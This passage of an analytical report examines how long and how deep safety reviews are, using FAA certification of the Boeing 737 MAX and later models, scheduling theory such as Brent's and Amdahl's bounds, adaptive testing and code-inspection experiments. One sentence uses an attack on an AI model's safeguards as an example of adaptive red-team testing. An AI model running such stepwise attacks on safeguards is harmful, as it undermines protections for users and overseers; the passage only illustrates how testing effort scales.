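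The share of MAX findings that the FAA delegated is also unclear. At the July 2019 hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked whether it was wise to have let Boeing certify 96% of its own work. Burleson replied that the FAA had never allowed self-certification, but he did not confirm or correct the number, and Collins did not explain what it was a percentage of. The share matters less than which findings the FAA kept. A regulator that keeps 40 of 1,000 findings may still be checking the important parts if those 40 carry most of the risk, but they won't help prevent a crash caused by a flaw in something it delegated.

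Elwell and other FAA officials argued that delegation gives the agency access to expertise it could not hire, and that European regulators rely on delegation even more. The danger is that the people making the findings also answer to the company. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a whistleblower named Kucera, who was responsible both for running engine tests on the FAA's behalf and for preparing the same engines to pass them. An hour of his work could count as checking or as preparation, depending on which job he was doing.

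### How MCAS got through

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it so that flying the MAX would feel like flying the previous generation of 737s. Elwell described it to senators as a small addition to an existing system, active only in a narrow range of flight conditions. Because pilots would not normally notice it, the FAA decided that they needed no specific training on it and that the training manuals did not have to mention it.

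MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both accidents the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up, according to Claims Journal's *‘I Like What I Saw,’ FAA Chief on Boeing 737 Max Test* (2020).

At the July 2019 hearing, Senator Joe Manchin summarised what others had found since the crashes. He said that Boeing had changed MCAS late in the design so that it could push the nose down much more aggressively, yet the system still relied on a single sensor. He also said that the FAA had never carried out its own assessment of MCAS and had delegated much of the oversight to Boeing.

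Elwell, by contrast, testified that the FAA was directly involved in the safety review of MCAS, that some of the 297 test flights tested its functions, and that FAA engineers and pilots took part in the flight test that evaluated MCAS in operation. But AIN reported that he also told senators the FAA had at first kept responsibility for MCAS because it was a new system, and had later delegated it to Boeing's authorised staff.

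Both accounts could be accurate if the FAA reviewed MCAS mainly before Boeing strengthened it. A safety assessment covers what happens when a system fails, which for MCAS depends on how far it can move the stabiliser. An assessment made before the change would have covered a weaker system with less dangerous failures. Elwell did not tell senators whether the FAA released MCAS before or after Boeing changed it, so this explanation is an inference. The flight tests don't settle the question either, because a flight can confirm that MCAS works as intended without showing what pilots would do when its sensor fails.

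Some people who should have known about MCAS did not. Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer, looked at the data after the Indonesian crash and saw the stabiliser moving repeatedly because of a faulty sensor reading, which he guessed was due to a software error. A few days later he learned that Boeing had designed the system to use one sensor and that the aircraft had been certified that way.

Jacobsen (2024) told a Senate committee that he understood why he had never heard of MCAS only when he read the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* in September 2020. The report included minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting where staff noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". Jacobsen concluded that Boeing had intentionally hidden the design from FAA engineers and airline pilots.

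The minutes are strong evidence that Boeing staff saw a disadvantage in drawing attention to MCAS. Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid more training. According to Manchin, it had promised Southwest Airlines millions of dollars in rebates if the MAX required simulator sessions. Even so, Elwell's testimony shows that some FAA staff knew about MCAS and had tested it. The problem may have been that FAA staff knew different things, and that not everyone who knew about MCAS knew how powerful it had become.

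Good Morning America reported that, according to an FAA official, Boeing's chief technical pilot was the agency's main contact on pilot training and manuals. Internal messages released by the House committee show that he told FAA officials MCAS was safe after describing its behaviour in a simulator as "egregious". More FAA reviewers would not have helped much if they had all relied on him.

### What the MAX case can show

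The MAX case shows that a regulator can spend 110,000 hours on a review over about five years and still miss a fault that destroys two aircraft, so high totals don't guarantee depth. It also somewhat supports the view that access and choice of target matter more than hours, because Jacobsen quickly recognised a serious design flaw once he saw the right data. But he already knew from the crash where to look, and an engineer searching the whole design beforehand would have had a much harder task.

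A simulator exercise from mid-2019 is better evidence, because it concerned a failure that had not caused either crash. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told senators that FAA staff reviewing a safety assessment had come across a failure they agreed was extremely unlikely. After the two accidents, they decided to test the assumption that pilots could recover from it. Several FAA pilots recovered, but "one or so" did not, and the FAA required a change. A few pilots in a simulator had found a problem that the original review left in place, because the FAA tested an assumption instead of accepting it. Bahrami didn't give the number of pilots or hours, so we can't say how much effort the discovery took.

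One accident case can't establish how good the review was overall. Suppose that a design reaches the regulator with 50 serious faults, and that reviewers have a 98% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

So even a review that is excellent on every item would usually miss something. A poor review that catches half of the faults would almost certainly miss something too, so one escaped fault does little to distinguish between the two. To tell them apart, we would need to know how many faults FAA staff found and corrected during the 110,000 hours, which Burleson and Elwell didn't say. They also didn't break the hours down by system, although the hours spent on MCAS would be far more informative than the total.

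The case also doesn't show that delegation caused the failure. FAA engineers might have accepted the same assumptions if they had reviewed MCAS themselves, as they did with the failure that Bahrami described. And it would be a mistake to judge the whole system of delegation by the aircraft that crashed, because its record is good in other respects. Elwell said that US commercial airlines had one passenger fatality in more than 90 million flights over the previous ten years. Airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit for that, so the record isn't a measure of how well certification works on its own.

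The 787's batteries are a second case, chosen because the FAA did focus on them. Its existing standards did not cover lithium-ion batteries properly, so it reviewed the literature and wrote special conditions, which took effect in November 2007. In January 2013, about 17 months after certification, a battery caught fire on an empty 787 in Boston. Nine days later, the crew of another 787 made an emergency landing after a battery malfunction, and the FAA grounded the fleet.

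The reviewers had identified the right component but did not prevent the failures. Gilligan explained that the batteries had not seemed critical, because they were meant to supply power only if some of the six generators failed. She also argued that certification had partly worked, since the aircraft's other protections meant that nobody was hurt. That is a fair defence of the aircraft but a less convincing one of the battery review. The FAA had spent over 200,000 hours on the 787 and still learned about this problem from aircraft in service, much as the NRC learned about the ESBWR's steam dryer from plants already running.

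### The review before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, about 20 months later, or roughly a third of the time the original certification took. The new review was also much narrower. Reviewers knew which function had failed and concentrated on the flight-control software, its safety assessment and pilot training.

The FAA kept more of the work for itself this time. Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency in 2019, testified that it was "not delegating anything to Boeing" in approving the flight controls, as Koenig reported for the Associated Press. The FAA also took back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, a check on each aircraft as it leaves the factory that is separate from approval of the design. It did not let Boeing resume this work for all new MAX and 787 aircraft until July 2026 (FAA,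 2026).

In May 2019 the FAA also set up a Technical Advisory Board to examine whether Boeing's proposed fix was good enough. Its members came from the US Air Force, NASA, a Transportation Department research centre and the FAA itself, and none had worked on certifying the MAX. A separate group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, brought together the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to study how the original certification of the flight controls had gone wrong. The FAA did not make the MAX's return to service wait for that group, so the two inquiries could run in parallel.

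The FAA could evaluate early versions of Boeing's new MCAS software but could not approve it until Boeing had finished it. Boeing gave the FAA its plan for the software on January 21, 2019, twelve weeks after the first crash. FAA pilots tested a prototype in a simulator and in the air, but by mid-May Boeing had still not submitted the final version.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later said that by October 2019 the company had spent more than 100,000 engineering and test hours on improving the MAX and had flown at least 814 test flights with the new software, according to AVweb's *Senate Committee Questions Boeing CEO On MAX Safety*. That is nearly as many hours as the FAA had spent on the whole original certification, but Boeing's hours went into designing and testing a repair, while the FAA's went into checking an aircraft.

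The revised MCAS could no longer activate on a single sensor's signal or activate repeatedly. Boeing also changed other parts of the flight-control software to remove very unlikely risks unrelated to the accidents. So even a narrow review led to repairs beyond the known fault, probably because people were re-examining the assumptions around it. While the review was under way, FreightWaves' *Senators blast FAA ‘stonewalling’ 737 MAX investigation* listed steps that remained after the software work, including a certification flight, an international panel's evaluation of pilot training and a review of all the design documents.

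The FAA's close attention to MCAS did not guarantee that its tests were independent of Boeing. *Boeing Tried To “Coach” FAA Pilots On 737 MAX*, from One Mile at a Time, quotes a congressional committee's finding that a Boeing employee inappropriately influenced an FAA simulator test during the recertification. The test measured pilots' reaction time to an MCAS failure, one of the most important assumptions. The committee also found that FAA test pilots were complicit in skewing simulator tests in favour of Boeing's assumptions about reaction times. If the committee was right, those hours of testing gave less assurance than they appeared to, even though FAA pilots were in the simulator.

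Critics outside the agency could not check the results. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, demanded the test data and argued that independent experts could not confirm the aircraft's safety without it. His objection is reasonable, but outsiders' inability to verify the review does not show that it was shallow.

The return-to-service review was shorter than the original one partly because it covered less, which left some work for later. As part of the agreement to return the MAX to service, Boeing committed to revising the safety assessments of key systems for the next model, the 737-10, including systems unchanged from earlier versions. Its engineers wrote an entirely new assessment for the computer that warns pilots of an approaching stall.

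### Three later aircraft

Three newer Boeing models show how much of a long certification can be spent on things other than testing. The flight totals come from Boeing and include flights by its own crews, so they don't measure the FAA's effort.

| Aircraft | Status in November 2026 | Test flights | Flight hours | Ground-test hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-7 | Certified August 3, 2026 | 441 | 686 | 349 |
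| 737-10 | Certified October 20, 2026 | 976 | More than 2,060 | About 1,040 |
| 777-9 | Not certified | About 1,700 by July | More than 4,800 by July | – |

The FAA (2026) described its work on the 737-7, the smallest MAX, as "almost a decade of extensive review". Yet the flight and ground tests in Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) total 1,035 hours, or 43 days if run continuously. The aircraft was therefore not being tested for most of that decade, though engineers spent some of the remaining time preparing the tests and analysing the results.

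Redesign accounts for part of the gap. According to Aerospace Testing International, the FAA required new flight-control software, an updated crew-alerting system and a redesigned engine anti-ice system before it would approve the 737-7. Boeing itself had discovered that the anti-ice system could overheat in rare conditions unless the pilots intervened, so the discovery is weak evidence of a deep FAA review. It does show that a long development can give a company time to find faults if its engineers keep looking.

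The 737-10, the largest MAX, logged three times as many flight hours as the 737-7 in less time. Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* notes that it first flew in 2021. Boeing used three test aircraft, often in parallel and sometimes all on the same day. Some of the flights tested features for the whole MAX family, including the new anti-ice system and an improved way to handle faulty angle readings. The 737-7's lower count therefore understates the testing behind its design.

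Boeing's progress figures for the 737-10 separate flight testing from paperwork unusually clearly. When the last planned certification flight took place in late July 2026, only 32% of the system safety assessments were complete, and the last formal review of how Boeing had developed its systems was 60% complete (Boeing, *737-10 completes final certification flight*, 2026). The FAA certified the aircraft on October 20, 12 weeks after Boeing announced the final flight.

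Boeing and the FAA probably did less than two-thirds of the safety analysis in those last 12 weeks. "Complete" probably meant that a document had reached its final form, and much of the work behind it had probably been done during the flight tests. According to Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don’t see*, published in March 2026, engineers often work on these assessments while the flight tests are going on. Boeing had to submit 31 in total. The team reported that many of the key ones were getting closer to final approval, though a lot of work remained.

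FAA staff still had a lot to read. One Boeing manager had seen a 15,000-page safety assessment. At two minutes a page, reading it would take one person 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. Several people could divide the reading, but someone would still have to understand how the parts fit together, because a failure in one system can cause another to fail. Boeing's accounts don't include the FAA's hours or how much of each document FAA staff read, so the last stage may have been fast because of good preparation, a large team or selective reading.

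The 737-10 also had to meet stricter rules. It was the first commercial aircraft to go through certification under the full requirements of a law Congress passed in 2020 after the crashes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). The law requires more documentation of safety assessments and more evaluation of how pilots respond. Shortly before approving the aircraft, the FAA decided that a software fault affecting automatic navigation during some aborted landings was not a safety problem, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

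Total flight hours are a poor guide to how close an aircraft is to approval. Boeing's much larger 777-9 has already flown more hours than the 787 had when the FAA certified it, but in July 2026 Boeing reported that only half of the planned certification testing was complete. The FAA authorises official testing in stages, and Boeing was still waiting for permission to begin some stages.

One remaining stage tests whether the aircraft can safely fly routes far from any airport where it could land in an emergency. In 2026 a seal inside its GE9X engines held up permission to begin that stage. GE Aerospace disclosed in February that it was studying a possible durability problem with the seal, and by April it had found the cause. It has been delivering engines with a redesigned seal since August, and its chief executive is aiming for FAA approval around the end of the year. These dates come from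 iXBT Live's *В США сертификация лайнеров Boeing 777-9 будет зависеть от одобрения авиадвигателей GE9X* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the trade publication FlightGlobal. If GE meets its target, finding the fault, fixing it and getting the fix approved will have taken about ten months.

Boeing needs a certification plan for the new seal before it can start the long-distance tests, although the test engines don't have to contain the seal. Planning, testing and approval can overlap to some extent, but the FAA will not certify the aircraft until it has approved the seal.

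GE certified the engine in September 2020, after about 5,000 hours of testing and 8,000 operating cycles. The concern about the seal became public more than five years later. As with the 787's batteries, extensive testing had not exposed a problem that emerged with longer use.

Other tests need particular places or weather. In November 2026 Boeing took one 777-9 to an airport in Bolivia, 3,104 metres above sea level, to test it in thin air, while another was in Iceland for crosswind landings and take-offs. It also brought a third aircraft back into use to speed up the programme, according to VietnamPlus' *Boeing thử nghiệm máy bay hai động cơ lớn nhất thế giới*. With more aircraft, Boeing can run the high-altitude and crosswind tests at the same time, but each crew still has to wait for suitable conditions. Boeing plans the first delivery for 2027 and has acknowledged that some flight testing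 may run into that year.

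## Theory: which review work can be divided and which must be done in order

Like the remaining tests on the 777-9, a calculation split among many processors has some parts that can run at the same time and others that must wait for another part's result. The mathematics computer scientists use to work out how long such a job takes also applies to a team of reviewers.

Let W be the total work in a review, measured in person-months, P the number of reviewers, and L the length of the critical path in months. In one month, P reviewers can do at most P person-months of work, so the duration T is at least W/P. The steps on the critical path can't overlap, so T is also at least L. Together these give

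T ≥ max(W/P, L)

Adding reviewers lowers W/P but doesn't change L. The two limits are equal when P = W/L. If the team is smaller than that, hiring can shorten the review. In a much larger team, most people would spend their time waiting.

### Four rounds of questions

Suppose that one difficult topic takes four rounds to settle. In each round the reviewers take 30 days to frame a question, the applicant takes 60 days to answer it, as NuScale asked to do, and the reviewers take 30 days to assess the answer. Each question depends on the previous answer, so the topic takes

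4 × (30 + 60 + 30) = 480 days

The calculation assumes that extra staff can't speed up any of the steps. A larger team might frame a question in less than 30 days, but even if the reviewers needed no time, the applicant's four answers would still take 240 days.

Other changes help more than staffing does:

| Change | Days for the topic |
|---|---|
| None | 480 |
| Reviewers draft the next question while assessing the last answer | 390 |
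| The applicant answers in 30 days | 360 |
| Three rounds instead of four | 360 |
| Two rounds, with answers in 30 days | 180 |

These changes can work against each other. If answers written in 30 days were so poor that the topic needed six rounds, it would take 540 days, longer than before.

Reviewers can also work on separate topics at the same time. Thirty such topics would take 39 years one after another, but only 480 days in parallel if both sides had enough people. The review would then end when the slowest topic did. If each topic had an independent 10% chance of needing a fifth round, the chance that at least one would need it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, so a realistic plan would allow 600 days.

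Some topics can't be reviewed fully in parallel. An accident analysis may depend on the design of a valve that is still under review. If the analysis waits for all four rounds on the valve, the two topics take 960 days. Starting it after two rounds cuts the total to 720 days, but a later change to the valve could force the reviewers to repeat part of the analysis.

### An upper limit on duration

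A review can't be shorter than W/P or L, but it could still be much longer than both. Brent proved a result in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) that rules this out for a well-organised job.

Imagine a job made of equal tasks, each taking one unit of time. With unlimited workers it would take L steps, with s₁ tasks in the first step, s₂ in the second, and so on. The tasks add up to W. If there are only P workers, they need sᵢ/P units of time for step i, rounded up to a whole number, which is never more than (sᵢ + P − 1)/P. Adding up all L steps gives

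T ≤ W/P + L(1 − 1/P) < W/P + L

The proof assumes that all tasks take the same time, that any worker can do any task, and that passing on results takes no time, but none of these assumptions is true of a safety review.

The equal-length assumption doesn't matter much. *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) allows tasks of any length and requires only that a free worker immediately start the next available task on a list. Graham showed that whenever a worker is idle, someone else is working on a task from one particular chain of dependent tasks. That chain can't be longer than L, so the periods when anyone is idle add up to at most L. Everyone is busy the rest of the time, and those periods add up to at most W/P. The same reasoning covers days spent waiting for an applicant, provided they count towards L and the applicant doesn't slow down when it receives many questions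 at once. GE-Hitachi did struggle with a large batch of questions during the ESBWR review.

The upper limit is never more than twice the lower one, so W, P and L are enough for a useful estimate. For example, suppose a design certification takes the NRC's average of 179,395 staff-hours, or about 1,076 person-months, and the 480-day topic is the critical path.

| Reviewers | W/P (months) | Lower limit (months) | Upper limit (months) |
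|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 69.6 |
| 60 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 33.7 |
| 120 | 9.0 | 15.8 | 24.8 |
| 600 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 17.6 |

Increasing the team from 20 reviewers to 60 saves at least 20 months, while a fivefold increase from 120 to 600 saves at most nine. The two lower limits are equal at about 68 reviewers.

The order in which people start tasks also affects how long a job takes. Suppose two workers have two one-day tasks and one two-day task. They finish in two days if one of them starts the long task immediately, but in three if they both do short tasks first. An extra worker can delay a job by changing who does which task, so that a long one starts late. Graham calculated that, in the worst case, going from four workers to five could lengthen a job by 60%, but he noted that some ordering of the tasks always lets the larger team finish at least as soon.

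Reviewers are also not interchangeable. *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints* (Garey and Graham, 1975) extended the model of identical processors to jobs that compete for limited resources. In a review, the limited resource might be a test rig or a specialist. If three topics each need 40 days from the agency's only expert on boron, they will take 120 days even if the topics are independent. Communication adds time too. *Bounds on the Performance of Work-greedy Assignment Schemes* (Manoharan) cites an upper limit that includes the largest communication delay along some chain of tasks.

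### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made a similar argument about computers with many processors. He estimated that managing data took up 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing work and that this part had to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. Data management alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

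Amdahl's paper has no equations. The usual formula, which Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, set out in order to criticise how people used it, is

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

If a share s of a review must be done in sequence, no team can finish the review more than 1/s times as fast as one person could. When a fifth of the work is sequential, for example, the limit is five times as fast.

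If the critical path consists entirely of reviewers' work, then s = L/W, and Amdahl's formula gives a duration of L + (W − L)/P, which is Brent's upper limit. Under Amdahl's law, everyone else stops while one person does the sequential part. A review with many independent topics can finish sooner, because the other reviewers can work on those topics in the meantime.

Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem faster. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had three programs whose sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. By Amdahl's formula, 1,024 processors should have run them about 110 to 200 times as fast as one. The group measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 because it made the problems larger and the sequential part hardly grew.

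Gustafson's version fits a review with a fixed time limit, such as the 30 days in the American executive order on AI. Suppose a fifth of those days go to sequential steps and 50 people share the work in the rest. They complete 0.2 + 0.8 × 50, or about 40 times as much work as one person would in the same month. So extra reviewers can make a review deeper even when they can't make it shorter, but they can't retest a repair that the developer hasn't made yet.

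### The cost of adding people

All these formulas assume that a new worker is immediately useful. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks argued that this is badly wrong for software projects. A project's cost grows with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress doesn't. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the project's goals and the plan of work. This training can't be divided among workers, so the total effort it takes rises in proportion to the number of newcomers.

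Communication can grow faster than the team does. If everyone's part has to fit with everyone else's, n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs who need to coordinate. Two people make one pair, four make six, and 60 make 1,770.

Suppose that every pair in a team meets for an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours. In a team of n people, each person then has 40 − (n − 1) hours left, and the team has n(41 − n). Ten people have 310 useful hours a week and 20 have 420, but 40 people have only 40. If each pair needs only ten minutes, useful hours keep rising until the team has about 120 people. To find the best team size, we therefore need both the formula for pairs and the time each pair has to spend talking.

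Brooks gives an example in which three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, so nine person-months remain and the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them. Brooks estimates that the project finishes as late as it would have without the newcomers.

Training alone doesn't produce that result. With two people still working in the third month, seven person-months of work would remain at the end of it, which five people could finish in another 1.4 months. The project would end after 4.4 months, compared with five if the manager had added nobody. For Brooks to be right, dividing the work again and testing the combined result would have to take another three person-months. He names both tasks but doesn't measure how long they take. He also calls his law, "Adding manpower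 to a late software project makes it later", an outrageous oversimplification.

Brooks also claims that a manager can plan for fewer people and more months, but not the reverse. This is true once a project has as many people as independent tasks. But adding reviewers can shorten an understaffed review with a long queue of separate topics, such as the early part of the US-APWR review.

### From writing software to reviewing it

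In one way, review work is easier to divide than programming, because its parts don't have to fit together into a product that runs. One reviewer can check a pump while another checks a pressure vessel, and a mistake by the first won't stop the second from finishing.

Eric Raymond's essay on Linux, *Release Early, Release Often*, argues that "Debugging is parallelizable". People looking for bugs have to talk to a coordinating developer but hardly at all to one another, so communication grows roughly in proportion to their number. Brooks, by contrast, thought that many software tasks can't be divided because debugging is sequential. They may be describing different parts of the job. Many people can search for faults at once, but someone then has to repair each fault and test the whole program again. The Linux developers also relied on many short rounds of work, with frequent releases that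 passed fixes on quickly and reduced duplicate work.

Serious hazards often come from the way parts interact, which is a harder problem for reviewers. The boron problem at NuScale involved the chemistry of the water, the way it circulated and the physics of the core. MCAS was dangerous because of its strength, its single sensor and what pilots would do when that sensor failed.

A design with 20 systems has 190 pairs of systems that might interact. If one reviewer examines all 20, that person knows both systems in every pair. If four reviewers take five systems each, only 40 pairs have both systems examined by the same person, and the other 150 are split between reviewers. With 20 reviewers, all 190 are split. Dividing the work more finely can therefore deepen the review of each system while leaving no particular person responsible for the interactions.

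An agency can assign people to examine the interactions, but they need to know what the other reviewers found, which adds a step to the critical path. It can also limit how many people do the central work. Brooks favoured Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which one expert does the central work and about nine others support it. A review could work the same way, with one person responsible for understanding the whole safety claim while assistants run calculations and trace documents. That person's reading speed would then limit the speed of the review.

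### Tests chosen in advance and tests chosen from results

Some steps must wait for earlier ones because testers don't know at the start what they should test. In non-adaptive testing, they choose every test before seeing any results, so all the tests can run at once. In adaptive testing, they use earlier results to choose later tests. *Submodular Maximization subject to a Knapsack Constraint* (2021) defines an adaptive round as a batch of queries that may depend only on answers from past rounds. The number of rounds is the length of the critical path, counted in batches of tests.

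Suppose a pump has 1,000 load settings and fails at one of them and at every higher one. Engineers know that it fails at the highest setting and want to find the lowest at which it does. If they test one setting at a time, always in the middle of the remaining range, each result rules out about half of that range, and ten tests are enough. If they have to choose all the tests in advance, they need 999, because skipping any setting could leave them unable to tell whether failure starts there or at the next one up.

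There are useful options in between. With k tests in each of r rounds, the engineers can distinguish (k + 1)ʳ possible answers.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Looking at the results once, halfway through, saves 94% of the tests, a large saving if each test destroys a pump. If the tests are cheap and can all run overnight, the single round of 999 is fastest.

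The advantage of adaptive testing depends on the problem. Suppose instead that exactly one of 1,000 components is faulty, and that engineers can run any group of components together and see whether the group fails. They can number the components in binary, using ten digits, and run one test for each digit on the components that have a 1 in that position. A failure means the faulty component's number has a 1 there, and a pass means it has a 0, so ten tests chosen in advance identify the component. This method fails if there are several faults or if a fault appears only some of the time.

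At the other extreme, an attack on an AI model's safeguards might need five correct steps, with ten options at each. A tester who can see whether each step worked needs at most 50 attempts, while one who has to write out complete attacks in advance might need all 100,000. There is a similar gap in compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from a small number of measurements. According to *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal* (2018), adaptive methods in that field can need exponentially fewer measurements than non-adaptive ones.

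### A proof that rounds can matter

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that running more queries at once can't replace additional rounds. One such problem is choosing the best k items out of n when the items overlap in value. An example would be choosing 20 tests out of 1,000 to cover as many kinds of failure as possible. A test adds less if the tests already chosen cover most of the same failures. A function f with this property of diminishing returns is called submodular. Formally, if T contains every item in S, and x is not in T, then

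f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T)

The algorithm can learn about f only by asking for its value on particular sets. *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) showed that when adding an item never lowers f, about log n batches of queries are both necessary and sufficient to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible value. This holds even when batches are very large, as long as their size grows no faster than some power of n.

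A better guarantee takes more rounds. Li, Liu and Vondrák showed in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* that as the guaranteed fraction approaches 1 − 1/e (about 63%), the number of rounds must grow as a power of n, which is much faster than log n.

These theorems can't be used to calculate how many rounds a review needs. They describe how the number of rounds grows for large n and leave out constant factors, so they don't imply that a choice among 1,000 tests takes ten rounds. They also concern the worst case. In another paper, *Approximation Guarantees for Adaptive Sampling*, Balkanski and Singer (2018) found that methods with few rounds do considerably better when the function meets some mild conditions.

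Safety reviews also differ from the problem in the theorems. Reviewers can't look up the exact value of a set of tests, because they don't know which faults exist. Returns also don't always diminish, because when two defects are dangerous only in combination, finding the second is worth more once someone has found the first. The theorems do show that effort can't always replace time. Whether it can in a particular review depends on how much the later tests need the results of earlier ones.

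### Three sources of minimum duration

A review can have a minimum duration because its steps depend on one another, because a physical or behavioural process takes time, or because some of the information it needs doesn't exist yet. These causes often occur together but have different remedies.

When each step of a review depends on the one before, the steps must be done in order, but this doesn't determine how many days they take. Four rounds of written questions can take 480 days, but if engineers can change a piece of software and retest it in a day, four rounds take less than a week. The minimum duration of a reactor review therefore doesn't automatically apply to AI reviews, even if both need the same number of rounds.

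Physical processes are harder to speed up. If an engine seal wears out after 3,000 hours of use, ten engines running for 500 hours each will not reveal the fault, even though they provide 5,000 hours of testing in three weeks. One engine running continuously would reveal it after 125 days. If the seal instead failed at random, at the same rate whether new or old, the ten engines would be as informative as one running for 5,000 hours. Engineers can sometimes speed up wear with heat or heavier loads, but then they have to show that the test causes the same kind of damage as normal use.

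Some behaviour can also take time to appear. Operators may start to rely too heavily on a warning system only after months without a false alarm, so watching a hundred operators for one day each wouldn't reveal the problem. Software that misbehaves on the sixth day of a task is easier to test if testers can simulate the passing days, but they can't do this if the task depends on replies from real people.

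Missing information differs from ordinary dependence between steps because reviewers may not know that they need it. A plan can include a valve test that the applicant has promised to finish by June, but when the NRC began reviewing the ESBWR, nobody could have scheduled a step for what was later learned about steam dryers at other plants. A critical path drawn at the start may therefore be too short.

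Instead of waiting for such a discovery, an agency can approve the design with wider safety margins or restrictions on its use, and require the company to report what it learns once the design is in service. The review finishes sooner, but part of the safety claim rests on an assumption that nobody has checked.

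## Experiments and emergency reviews: what more reviewers achieved

The bounds on parallel work show the maximum time a larger team could save. Researchers have to compare reviews with different numbers of reviewers to learn how much time a larger team saves in practice and whether it finds more faults. Regulators review too few reactors and aircraft, of too many different kinds, for a clean comparison, but software companies inspect code often enough for researchers to run an experiment.

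### An experiment on code inspections

In a code inspection, colleagues read part of a program separately, then meet to pool the faults they found, and the program's author fixes them. Lucent Technologies, an American telephone-equipment maker, needed about 1,500 inspections for a typical release of its main telephone switch, each with four or more participants. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested whether each inspection needed that many people.

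They followed 88 inspections over 18 months on a real project, a compiler for the switch's programmers. For each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, they randomly chose reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also randomly chose whether one team or two inspected the code, and whether a team had one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to repair the faults the first team found before the second team began.

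Pairs of reviewers found more faults per thousand lines than single reviewers did, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two separate teams also found no more than one team with the same total number of people. The hours spent rose with the number of reviewers, but the third and fourth reviewers brought no measurable benefit.

Team size made no difference to calendar time either. The median wait from the request to the end of the meeting was about 10 working days for almost every arrangement. At the median rate of 22 person-hours per thousand lines, a typical piece of code needed less than seven person-hours of reading and meeting, so most of the 10 days went to waiting for people who were busy with other work.

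The exception was two teams of two reviewers with a repair between their inspections, which took 20 working days. The extra round doubled the elapsed time, a delay that Porter and Votta, in *What Makes Inspections Work?*, traced to scheduling the second inspection. A team assigned full time to one review could largely avoid this problem.

There is little evidence on extra rounds. Lucent's developers complained that repairing code twice disrupted their schedules, and the researchers dropped this arrangement after nine inspections, only four of which used teams of two. Repairing the code first didn't help the second team find more faults in those inspections. But the researchers were counting new faults, and a safety reviewer also needs a second round to check that the repair works.

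The result for teams of four is puzzling. Reviewers seldom found the same fault, so four people should have brought about twice as many faults to the meeting as two. The larger meetings rejected a higher share of the reviewers' reports, possibly including some real faults. Chance may also have hidden a difference, as there were only 13 inspections by a single team of four and 26 by a single pair. The researchers didn't know how many faults the code contained, so they couldn't calculate what share each team had caught.

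The choice of reviewers seems to have mattered more than their number. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) re-examined the large differences that team size had left unexplained. According to Porter and Votta, the code and the particular people reading it accounted for 50% of the variation in faults found, and the number and order of teams for only 3%.

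The instructions given to reviewers also mattered. In another experiment that Porter and Votta describe, 23 teams of three inspected software requirements. Reviewers who each searched for a particular class of fault found more faults than reviewers who all searched for everything, whether or not the latter used a checklist. They were also no worse at noticing faults outside their own class.

Lucent later saved time by replacing the meeting with a web-based system that let authors start repairs while reviewers were still reading. In early results, inspections finished about 25% sooner, with no apparent loss in faults found.

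### The fault-finding curve

A simple formula predicts how quickly the benefit of extra reviewers shrinks. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies of usability problems, which are features of a program that confuse or obstruct its users. Suppose there are N problems and each reviewer independently has a probability λ of finding any one of them. A single reviewer misses a given problem with probability 1 − λ, and n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. On average they find

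found(n) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ)

The mean values across the studies were N = 41 and λ = 0.31. With these values, the first reviewer finds 12.7 problems, the fifth adds 2.9 and the tenth adds less than half a problem.

Raising the value of each discovery doesn't much change the number of reviewers worth paying for. When Nielsen and Landauer valued a discovered problem at $15,000, that number was 16 expert evaluators. When they valued it at $200,000 and doubled the costs, the number was 21.

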